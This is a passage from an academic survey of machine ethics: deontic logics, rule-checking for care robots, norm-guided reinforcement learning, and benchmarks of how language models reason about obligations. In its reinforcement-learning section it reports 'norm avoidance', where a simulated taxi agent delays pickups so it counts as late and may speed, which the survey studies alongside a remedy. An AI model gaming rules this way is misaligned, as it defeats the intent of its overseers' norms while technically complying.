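Any logic can lead to wrong conclusions if it starts from wrong facts. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner could still behave unethically if its perception gave the reasoner incorrect inputs. If the hospital robot's map wrongly places it in the corridor, valid reasoning will lead it to speed up.

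### Many logics in one prover

The robot's rules show that the choice of logic matters, and logicians disagree about which one is right. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre developed the LogiKEy framework so that people can compare logics on the same example with the same software.

LogiKEy uses provers for *higher-order logic*, which can make general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual things. It treats a sentence as a function that gives "true" or "false" for each possible world, so programmers can write the ranking account of O(q|p) as an ordinary formula of higher-order logic. Defining one ranking-based logic, Lennart Åqvist's system E, takes about thirty lines of code. LogiKEy's designers proved that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

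They tested SDL and system E on an example from data protection:

- Companies must process personal data lawfully.
- If a company has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- If it has processed them lawfully, it must keep them, because of an agreement with the customer.
- A company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

These norms have the same structure as the robot's three rules. In SDL, the prover found a contradiction within a few milliseconds. It also proved that somebody ought to kill Mary, the only other person in the example. In system E, a program that searches for models found one in which all the norms are true, and another in which there is no duty to kill Mary.

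The example is small, but LogiKEy has also handled a long philosophical argument. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised the argument, and the provers helped them find and fix some minor errors. The computer verified that the conclusion follows from the premises, but philosophers can still dispute the premises.

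A common objection is that higher-order logic is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can determine for every formula whether it is valid. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that many practical problems belong to simpler, decidable parts of the logic, and that the provers pass these to specialised solvers. Their experiments mostly support this. An exception was a version of stit logic with time, which requires infinitely many worlds, while the model-finding programs search only finite models. Tools that usually work are good enough for testing rules in an office, but a robot that must act within a second probably needs something simpler.

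They expect the disagreement over which logic is right to last and conclude that users should be able to choose. This is sensible for research, but a working robot needs one answer at a time, and several logics that avoid deriving the duty to kill Mary give different answers about what a robot in the wrong ward should do.

### Writing rules for a care robot

SLEEC rules are meant to be readable by people who are not logicians. The letters stand for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users can agree on such rules and check them. Each rule has a trigger and a response, often with a time limit, and may have exceptions that begin with "unless". Their main example is a prototype robot that helps a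 person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In plain English, three of its rules are:

1. At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy. In that case, remind them later.
2. If the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
3. If someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call within 4 minutes.

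Rule 3 is meant to respect the person's autonomy. A robot can't detect autonomy, so the designers substituted assent, which it can detect through speech recognition.

One checking tool found that if a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off soon afterwards, Rule 2 requires a call while Rule 3 still forbids it. Another tool found that Rule 3 forbids calling help for anyone who is unconscious, because they cannot assent. "Does not assent" covers both refusal and silence, which call for opposite responses.

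Calinescu and colleagues made two changes to Rule 3. The ban on calling now applies only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to test this, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. They also shortened the ban to one minute, which leaves time to call about the fire. But the shorter ban applies even when there is no fire, so after one minute Rule 3 no longer stops the robot from calling against the person's wishes. Keeping the ban and letting the smoke alarm override it would be closer to the original purpose, and their description of the running robot does mention giving the alarm priority.

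These examples support the objection that translating a moral rule into symbols already involves deciding hard questions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) says people settle the ethical questions earlier, when they agree on the rules, and standard solvers can then apply them. Yet the question of unconscious people arose only after the rules were written. A better reply is that formal rules make such mistakes easier to find, though the tool could find this one only because somebody had specified that the robot must be able to get help for an unresponsive person. It would have missed a problem that nobody had thought to describe.

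Calinescu and colleagues also show how to check a robot's design against the rules. In their example, engineers design the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool produces a sequence of events in which the robot is fetching ingredients when someone falls, and more than four minutes pass before it calls for help.

Norms with vague words are harder to check, because it is unclear how slow "slowly" is, or whether someone half-watching television is "busy". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a sentence can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, and illustrates the approach with one case study. The hospital robot's speed could then count as slow to degree 0.7. This avoids a sharp boundary between slow and fast, but somebody still has to choose the degrees and decide how slow is slow enough.

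No list of exceptions is likely to be complete, and Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing on this point. They suggest that robots should be able to adapt their rules to new users and settings, but describe this as an unsolved problem. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a way to enforce SLEEC rules while a system is running, with "hedge clauses" that give a principle more or less weight depending on the context. Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling a project if the people involved can't agree on the rules or the robot can't detect what the rules depend on.

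### Norms that depend on beliefs

Like the people in the trapped miners case, a machine can act only on the information it has. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) therefore lets the condition of a norm refer to beliefs ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). If a self-driving car has no information about cyclists and moves right, it breaks the rule "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist there", but not the rule "don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist there".

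Each norm has a weight, and the machine chooses the action with the lowest total weight of violations. Suppose an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind. The car ought to move right to let it pass (weight 1), but ought not to move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2).

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in place | 1 | 1 |

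If the car has no information about cyclists, the logic assumes the worst case, so the car should stay in place. But if there is no cyclist, moving right would have been better. Engesser and Ciabattoni remove this mismatch by rewording both norms in terms of belief. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. They prove that when all norms have this form and the machine's beliefs are accurate, the best decision given its beliefs is also the best given the facts.

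The condition about accurate beliefs is essential. Suppose the car wrongly believes there is no cyclist. The reworded norms then require it to move right, and it violates neither of them if it hits the cyclist. We would want to add that the car ought to have noticed the cyclist, but the logic can't express a duty to have a belief. It also can't express the duty of Åqvist's bank guard to know about a robbery.

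The weights also deal with broken duties. Inside the ward, the hospital robot violates two norms if it moves quickly and only one if it moves slowly. But because the weights are added together, several minor violations can outweigh a serious one, as three of weight 1 outweigh one of weight 2, unless the designers choose the numbers with such combinations in mind.

The logic is simple enough for practical use because only basic sentences can be obligatory. We can't write O(p ∨ q), so Ross's inference about the letter can't arise, but we also can't express Smith's duty to fight in the army or perform public service. The restriction lets a program quickly translate a decision of the reworded kind into a standard optimisation problem called weighted MaxSAT. That problem can be hard to solve in the worst case, though good solvers exist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation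 and illustrate the logic only with small examples.

### Judging an act together with its purpose

The systems described so far start from norms that people supply. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to derive norms from one principle, the first version of Kant's categorical imperative. Under this principle, we should act only on a *maxim*, or principle of action, that we can also will to be a universal law. Olson represents a maxim as an act done for a purpose. A maxim is permissible if the act would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted in the same way.

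For example, Karli wants to get money for travel by falsely promising Jan to repay it. The proof that this is wrong goes roughly as follows.

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes false promises to get it.
2. Somebody else also wants travel money, so people make false promises.
3. If people make false promises to repay, nobody believes such promises.
4. Karli therefore wills a world in which her promise would not get her the money.
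5. By acting on her maxim, she also wills that her promise will get her the money, which is a contradiction.

Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against having more leisure by never helping anyone. The logic includes purposes, which is meant to let it distinguish a murderer who cuts someone from a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save their life. Olson works out all three proofs by hand, but mentions Singh's earlier formalisation of the same principle, which was tested in a theorem prover.

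One of the rules behind these proofs is too strong, for a reason familiar from Mally. Under this rule, if p → q, then anyone who wills p also wills q. The implication need only be true in the agent's world, not provable, and the proofs apply the rule to background facts about promises and jobs. Suppose the surgeon has not yet operated. "The surgeon operates in order to save the patient" is then false, so it materially implies every sentence and its negation. A surgeon who wills to act on this maxim therefore wills contradictory things, which another of Olson's rules forbids, so the operation comes out as impermissible. Restricting the rule to provable implications, as Lokhorst and Goble did with Mally's Law I, would prevent this, but the proofs would then need another way to use the background facts.

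Olson acknowledges that the test's result can depend on how we describe an act. We could truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as "destroying a collection of cells", and it might pass the test under that description. Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, so the method reduces the need to supply moral views in advance but doesn't remove it.

The choice of Kant's principle is disputed. *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) reports on a November 2026 tutorial where the economist Marcus Pivato discussed how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is correct. One proposal is to treat the theories as voters and count their votes. A machine could count the votes, but people would have to decide which theories get one.

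### When an order conflicts with other duties

Norms can also conflict with what a user has told a machine to do. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated rescue vehicles that have orders to save one particular victim but may come across others on the way. The vehicles are supposed to avoid hazardous areas. They don't prove theorems about obligation. Instead, rules revise the vehicle's plan as it goes along. The researchers compared five designs on the same 1,000 random maps:

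- The *amoral* agent only follows the order.
- The *utilitarian* agent also turns aside for other victims when this increases a score based mainly on lives saved and lost.
- The *deontic* agent follows the order but avoids hazards.
- The *utilitarian-deontic* agent turns aside for other victims and avoids hazards.
- The *dutiful* agent does the same, but turns aside only if it can still save the assigned victim in time.

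The table shows the results when crossing a hazard broke the norm but cost no extra time.

| Agent | Saved the assigned victim | Entered hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% | yes |
| Utilitarian | 63% | yes |
| Deontic | 81% | never |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 51% | never |
| Dutiful | 81% | never |

The dutiful agent also saved more people on average than the utilitarian-deontic one (1.54 against 1.36). So treating the order as a commitment helped, even when the aim was to save as many people as possible.

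However, obeying the hazard norm made the deontic and dutiful agents fail to save the assigned victim in about one case in five, while the amoral agent saved the victim every time. When crossing a hazard also took extra time, the deontic agent did better than the amoral one, with 81% against 73%, because the detours were often quicker. The two agents that kept to the order and avoided hazards complied perfectly in both versions, but only because entering a hazard counted as a violation and leaving the assigned victim to die did not. By choosing which norms to count, the designers had already decided the moral question of whether a rescuer should drive through smoke to reach someone.

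## Can an agent that learns from rewards be held to such norms?

The simulated rescue vehicles followed rules that people had written. Many artificial agents instead learn by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions, receives a number (the *reward*) after each one, and gradually learns to act in a way that brings as much reward as possible. The usual model of its surroundings is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A *policy* gives an action for each state, and we compare policies by the total reward we expect from them, usually giving later rewards less weight.

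### A penalty works as a price

The simplest way to add a norm is to subtract something from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. Suppose a delivery robot can take a forbidden shortcut worth 10 or a detour worth 6. With a penalty of 3, the shortcut is still worth 7, so the robot learns to take it. The penalty has to exceed 4 to make the detour better. If the training program misses half the violations, the penalty has to exceed 8.

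The designer therefore needs to know how much the agent could gain from a violation and how often the program will detect one. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advises against penalties because, if rewards have no upper limit, no penalty is sure to be large enough. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it would raise a negative reward to zero, and a second violation would not reduce the reward any further.

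The alternative is to treat the norm as a constraint, which rules out the shortcut before the agent compares rewards.

| Treatment of the norm | Shortcut | Detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 10 | 6 | shortcut |
| Penalty of 3 | 7 | 6 | shortcut |
| Penalty of 5 | 5 | 6 | detour |
| Penalty of 5, applied half the time | 7.5 | 6 | shortcut |
| Constraint | ruled out | 6 | detour |

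Some recent designs still use penalties. In *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximises its task reward minus a weighted sum of its violations. This may suit norms that people are willing to trade against other goals, but not a norm that is meant to hold however much reward the agent could gain by breaking it.

Constraints can leave an agent with no guidance, because sometimes every available action breaks a norm and is ruled out. This can happen when the hospital robot is already in the forbidden ward. The robot then needs a contrary-to-duty norm, such as the rule to move slowly there, and a way to compare violations.

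### Filtering what an agent has learned

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a filter of this kind in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). They left the trained policy unchanged and added a "normative supervisor", which does three things at each step:

1. It translates the norms and the agent's situation into defeasible deontic logic, where stronger rules can defeat weaker ones.
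2. It runs a theorem prover called SPINdle to find out which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
3. It removes the actions that don't comply, and the policy chooses the best of the rest.

They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" norm against eating ghosts. But the program had information only about where the characters were, whether the ghosts were edible, and Pac-Man's possible actions, which were stopping or moving in one of four directions, so the researchers also had to write rules defining what counts as eating. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and could be in the next cell to the north.

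The table shows the results for a policy that had learned to hunt edible ghosts, with 100 games in each row.

| Norm | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid dangerous spots | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

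The supervisor almost eliminated the forbidden behaviour without any retraining. The rare violations in the third row could happen either when Pac-Man was trapped in a corner or when he ate a power pellet and the blue ghost in the same move. In the second case, the ghost wasn't yet edible before the move, so the rule about what counts as eating didn't apply. The researchers used the supervisor's log of violations to find four risky places in the maze and added a norm against entering them. This removed the violations but also lowered the average score.

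If no action complies with the norms, the supervisor chooses a "lesser evil". To score each action, it assumes that the action is obligatory and subtracts the number of norms defeated from the number applied. The score provides some guidance but depends on how people word the norms. For example, if they write one prohibition as two rules, breaking it counts twice.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), by another group, rebuilds the supervisor with a different reasoning program and compares the two versions over 1,000 games. The reasoning program can therefore be replaced without changing the learned policy.

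### Learning with the norms in view

A filter added after training can't help an agent plan ahead. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route includes a private road it may not use. The filter stops the car at the entrance, and it has to turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must break a rule whether it goes on or turns back. It could have avoided the problem by taking the norm into account from the start.

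In *norm-guided reinforcement learning*, the supervisor therefore also works during training. It gives the agent a second score, which is negative for a violation and zero otherwise. The agent learns to predict its total reward and its total violation score separately. The agent then looks for the policies with the best violation score and uses reward only to choose among them.

The size of the penalty no longer matters. Doubling it doubles every policy's violation score, so the policies stay in the same order. In the delivery robot's case, a penalty of 0.1 would be enough to rule out the shortcut.

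*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) tested this method on a Pac-Man game with a 5 × 3 grid and one ghost. Neufeld reports that filtering alone had badly reduced the agent's scores and wins. When the norms also guided its learning, the agent performed substantially better and got into fewer situations where a violation was inevitable.

However, the first version of the method couldn't handle contrary-to-duty norms, because it gave every violation the same penalty. Neufeld illustrates the problem with a "pacifist merchant" who carries goods across a map to a market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack there, the merchant must negotiate by giving up the goods. The only route to the market passes through one dangerous area. Once the merchant is there, every action breaks the first norm, so fighting and negotiating get the same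 penalty. The merchant then chooses to fight, because fighting lets it keep the goods.

Neufeld solves this by counting violations. Negotiating breaks only the norm against being in the area, whereas fighting also breaks the duty to negotiate, so negotiating is better. The merchant should also avoid a second dangerous area, since the route doesn't require entering it.

Counting violations doesn't distinguish serious ones from minor ones. It can also give odd results if later violations have less weight, as later rewards usually do. If the weight falls by a tenth at each step, a violation ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as one now, so the agent would prefer two of those to one violation now. Alcaraz recommends giving all violations equal weight when the task has a fixed end.

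In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted a technique from safety research to minimise penalties for violations. Their case studies cover contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that involve time.

### Obligations with probabilities

Some norms allow for occasional failure. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home care robot that earns rewards for helping someone shower, making breakfast and giving medication reminders as quickly as possible. People expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, but that may not be the quickest order.

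Makarova and Abbas express such norms in *expected act utilitarianism*, a probabilistic version of stit ("sees to it that") logic. In this logic, an agent ought to see to it that p if p holds whenever the agent acts optimally. An action is optimal if no other action has a higher expected value. The statement p can itself be about probability, for example "with probability at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal".

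Their algorithm looks for a policy that brings a high reward while meeting such a requirement:

1. Start with a policy that meets the requirement.
2. For each state, calculate the probability of success under the current policy.
3. For each alternative action, calculate the probability of success if the agent takes that action once and then returns to the current policy. Discard actions that fall below the required probability.
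4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if that is an improvement.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the algorithm always stops at a policy that meets the requirement and that no single permitted switch could improve. But the proof has a gap, because step 3 tests a new action as if the agent would take it once and then return to its current policy. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver medicine, and its current policy is to deliver it now. It earns 10 for every moment it waits and nothing after the delivery. Waiting once and then delivering still guarantees delivery and earns more, so waiting passes the test in step 3 and the algorithm switches to it. But a policy prescribes the same action whenever the robot is in the same state, so the robot now waits forever. The algorithm could avoid this by checking the whole new policy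 before accepting a switch.

Even when the final policy meets the requirement, it may be far from the best. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small decision processes. In the first, with four states, it found the best policy that met the requirement. In the second, with six states, a robot had to reach a target with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best one that met the requirement was worth 78.71. Occasional random switches helped. When the robot had to avoid a hazard with probability at least 0.85, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at the most successful switching rate.

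The method requires knowing the probability of every step from one state to another, which Alcaraz considers unrealistic for large environments. It doesn't handle conflicting norms, and the algorithm can't start if no policy meets the requirement.

In expected act utilitarianism, what an agent ought to do depends on which actions are best, so the method also raises the question of where that ranking comes from. Makarova and Abbas suspect that, for some obligations, adding up rewards for single steps can't produce the right ranking. We would then have to specify which whole courses of events are best, and the obvious way is with a logical formula. They point out that this is circular, because the ranking was supposed to explain the obligation that the formula states.

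### From arguments to a trained taxi

Alcaraz named a design π-NoCCHIO after Pinocchio, the puppet who needs a cricket to act as his conscience. In this design, a program acts as the conscience. It represents the views of several interested parties, such as a taxi company and the police, and each party contributes arguments about when a norm applies.

For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The company argues that taxis are an exception. The police argue that the exception doesn't hold if there is a parking space nearby. If there is one, the police's argument defeats the company's, and the norm applies again. A taxi that stops on the road then receives a violation score of −1.

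As in norm-guided learning, the agent learns to predict rewards and violations separately. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting near a parking space, and the taxi has four options.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

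The taxi keeps the two actions without violations, then chooses to drive at 50 km/h because that has the higher reward. If every action broke a norm, it would choose among those with the fewest violations.

Alcaraz trained such agents for two million steps in a simulated town on a 10 × 10 grid. In the first version, the agent learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. It lost the other two because it couldn't tell when the time of day was about to change. In another version, people could switch off the exceptions to the speed limit. The training program simulated this at random, and the agent learned to slow down when it happened.

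Ranking norms strictly first can make an agent too cautious. If every journey carried a tiny risk of a violation, a taxi would do best to stay parked. Alcaraz therefore also tested a version with a margin of tolerance. With a margin of one violation, the taxi took a shortcut across the pavement and earned more than the strict version, which stayed off the pavement. But the margin applies again at every decision, so it doesn't limit the taxi to one violation per journey.

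Unlike the supervisor for Pac-Man, the program with the arguments is needed only during training. This keeps the parties' arguments private and saves computation, but adding a new norm requires retraining the agent.

A separate part of the pipeline learns exceptions to known norms from data about behaviour. This could save people from writing every argument by hand.

### Agents that create their own exceptions

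In one version of the town, the taxi earned the highest possible reward without any violations, but in a way nobody had intended. The speed limit exempted taxis that were running late, and a taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late. The agent learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger so that it could drive fast.

An agent can bring about an exception to a norm in order to use it. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to adopting a dog during a lockdown because dog owners may go outside. Neither a larger penalty nor a stricter constraint would solve the problem, because the agent has broken no rule.

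Alcaraz's remedy is to track who is responsible for an exception. An agent is responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. After minimising violations, the agent minimises the cases where it departs from a norm because of an exception it is responsible for. A tram that may speed only when it is late would then have no reason to wait for extra passengers and speed afterwards.

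Alcaraz compared several versions of this idea on six small test cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one case, the basic remedy worked in four, and the most elaborate version worked in all six. That version also excuses an agent that created the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, for instance by sharing energy with its neighbours. These results show that the definitions work on cases built to illustrate them. In a real town, someone would also have to specify which goals are legitimate.

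### Recognising the facts

In all these experiments, the agents were given the relevant facts directly. The Pac-Man program supplied exact positions, Makarova and Abbas labelled the states of their decision processes, and the taxi's grid specified which squares were road or pavement. A real taxi would have to recognise a pavement or a free parking space from camera images. Alcaraz suggests using an image classifier or a language model for this, but notes that it would be more complex and expensive.

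Missed violations affect these designs differently. Suppose a program detects the delivery robot's forbidden shortcut only half the time. If the program is a filter, the robot takes the shortcut whenever the program misses it. If the robot learns with avoiding violations ranked first, half the penalties are still enough to make the shortcut worse than the detour. But if the program never detects that the shortcut is forbidden, neither design prevents the robot from taking it.

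False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the program wrongly reports a violation once in every thousand detours, a robot that puts avoiding violations strictly first will prefer any action that never triggers a report, even if that means never delivering a parcel. A margin of tolerance would solve this, but it would also allow real violations that are equally rare.

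## Do language models follow these laws when they reason about norms?

The taxi and the hospital robot received their norms as formulas, rules or scores. Today's most capable artificial agents are language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text. They can read a rule in plain English, so their makers write norms for them in prose. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has written a constitution for its model Claude. A model can use these documents without anyone translating them into symbols, but no prover checks what the model infers from them.

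### Norms written in prose

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values can conflict. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who wants help harming another person, where being helpful would conflict with avoiding harm. Because such broad goals don't settle what to do, the Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command".

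Under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI's own boundaries come first. Developers who build on the model give instructions within those boundaries, and users give instructions within the developers' limits. If a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, a customer can't cancel that instruction by asking for help with a tax return. The Spec's rules also differ in strength. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only the Spec itself can contain "root-level" rules, the strongest kind. Users can explicitly override "user-level" principles. "Guidelines" are weaker still, because context can override them implicitly.

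This works much like Horty's default rules, where a higher-priority rule defeats a lower one. But a ranking of levels doesn't help when two rules on the same level conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, describes two tie-breaks: explicit instructions beat implicit ones, and later instructions beat earlier ones. These work when a user changes their mind, but they can't resolve a conflict between two rules of the Spec that are both explicit and equally old. Mowshowitz listed conflicts within a level among the longer-term worries. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* added that the preamble, which states the company's general aims, should help when it is unclear how to apply the document.

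The Spec expresses several notions from deontic logic in ordinary words. Besides prohibitions and defaults, it has contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should make its mistakes visible, a duty that arises only once it has made one. Mowshowitz also mentions a new rule against getting around a prohibition by delegating the act or doing it indirectly. This rule closes a gap familiar from the logic of agency, where a duty not to do something yourself need not forbid letting someone else do it.

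When the norms don't cover a case, standard deontic logic (SDL) counts everything as permitted, and a robot that acts only on proof does nothing. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI instead asks models to use judgment in such cases, based on what people intend and value. Anthropic's constitution seems to rely on judgment even more, since Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. A description of good character contains fewer sentences of the form "p ought to be", so deontic logic applies to less of it.

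To follow any such document, a model must at least be able to judge what a norm implies, apply norms to particular cases, and do what they require. People can have one of these abilities without another. For example, an accountant may calculate every client's tax correctly but evade their own.

### Judging what follows from a norm

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested the first ability in five models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Microsoft's Phi-4. Each of the 640 problems had one premise and one possible conclusion, and the models had to say whether the conclusion follows. Some problems fit common sense, some went against it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some used made-up words.

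The problems follow 11 patterns, eight of which involve only obligation, permission and "not". On these eight, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 91% of the time when the prompt contained no solved examples. It never accepted an invalid inference such as "You are allowed not to drive a car, so you must not drive a car", whereas Llama 3.1 8B accepted such inferences about half the time.

The most surprising failures are on the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", which follows in SDL from its law against conflicts. The table shows how often each model accepted this step and its *contrapositive*, from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

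| Model | Op, so Pp | ¬Pp, so ¬Op |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 68% | 93% |

Both inferences depend on the fact that everything obligatory is also permitted, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other.

The wording of the problems explains part of the inconsistency. In one problem, GPT-4o was told that you must look after your health, but it refused to infer that you "can choose to" do so, saying that this wording makes it optional. Many English speakers would agree. The researchers list five ways of expressing permission, and if the problems use them equally often, "can choose to" can explain at most 20 of the 43 percentage points that GPT-4o lost. The other wordings can also mislead. For example, "You are permitted to pay your taxes" is true, but it suggests that you don't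 have to.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not make it reliable. With this prompt, it accepted both inferences in the table 78% of the time, so it improved on one and got worse on the other. Its score on the step from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to" fell from 72% to 32%, even though this step only restates what "forbidden" means. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o accepted this step in every sensible problem but in only 45% of those that went against common sense.

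### When the right answer is disputed

The other three patterns involve "or" and include Ross's inference about the letter and free choice permission. For all three, the benchmark counts the ordinary judgement as correct and SDL's answer as wrong. The table shows how often three of the models accepted each inference.

| Inference | In SDL | In the benchmark | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
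| You must do A, so you must do A or B | valid | invalid | 60% | 90% | 33% |
| You may do A, so you may do A or B | valid | invalid | 43% | 100% | 0% |
| You may do A or B, so you may do A | invalid | valid | 90% | 100% | 70% |

(The paper's full results seem to have the headings of the two permission patterns swapped. Its discussion and its examples of errors fit only the arrangement shown here.)

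Føllesdal and Hilpinen thought Ross's inference valid but misleading, so they would mark the first row the other way. Llama 3.3 70B's answers are a problem whichever account of these inferences is right, because it accepted every example of both permission patterns. Together, those patterns let someone infer permission to steal the teapot from permission to have tea. The test covered only single steps, so we don't know whether the model would have accepted the whole argument.

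When the prompt included one solved example of each pattern, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 84% to 97%, with full marks on all three disputed patterns. But one of the examples was Ross's letter, labelled as an inference that doesn't follow, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the model reasons about "ought". Ozeki and colleagues warn that it may come from matching surface patterns.

The disputed patterns also affect the study's comparison between reasoning about norms and reasoning about knowledge. The study matched the first eight patterns with 480 problems about what is certain or possible, and all five models scored higher on these than on the problems about norms. But the problems about certainty have no counterpart to the three patterns with "or", and recalculating the scores on only the eight shared patterns changes the comparison.

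| Model | Norms, all 11 patterns | Norms, 8 shared patterns | Certainty, 8 shared patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 92% | 92% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 83% | 92% |

Only Phi-4 still has a large gap, so most of the apparent difficulty with norms came from questions on which logicians disagree.

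In another set of problems with two premises, the models often made mistakes when a rule's condition was not met. If first-year students must submit an assignment and Mia is not a first-year student, it doesn't follow that she is free not to submit one, because another rule may require it. A model that misses this will treat people as free of a duty whenever one rule doesn't impose it.

### The influence of the word "must"

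In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether models recognise obligations by their meaning or by words such as "must", "should", "ought to" and "have to". They added one of these expressions to each of 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation, and asked models whether each version was "deontic". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as deontic. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1% and 86%.

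A yes could be correct. "You must take an umbrella" states that you have an obligation, even if you have none, and the question could be about either what the sentence states or whether you actually have the obligation. When Park and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without "must".

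The comparison with people is better evidence of a bias. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding words such as "should" raised people's average rating of everyday sentences from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9. GPT-4o also gave low ratings to implicit duties. For sentences about what people owe others because of their role or a request, people gave an average of 3.1 without any keyword and GPT-4o gave 0.3. This could matter for a model that reads a prose specification, since writers often use "should" for mild advice and may state a serious duty without any such word.

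The bias is fairly easy to reduce. On average, six models classed 88% of the altered everyday sentences as deontic, but only 28% when the prompt included four labelled examples and asked for reasons. The models also read 110 stories in which something prevented a person from fulfilling an obligation, and had to say whether the obligation still applied. The keywords made little difference there. They seem to affect how models classify a sentence more than how they reason about a situation.

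### Letting a prover check the inference

A language model can also leave the inference to a prover. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, built such a system on LogiKEy, the framework for running many logics in one prover. It starts with premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows, all in English, and works in four steps:

1. A language model translates everything into formulas of a chosen logic.
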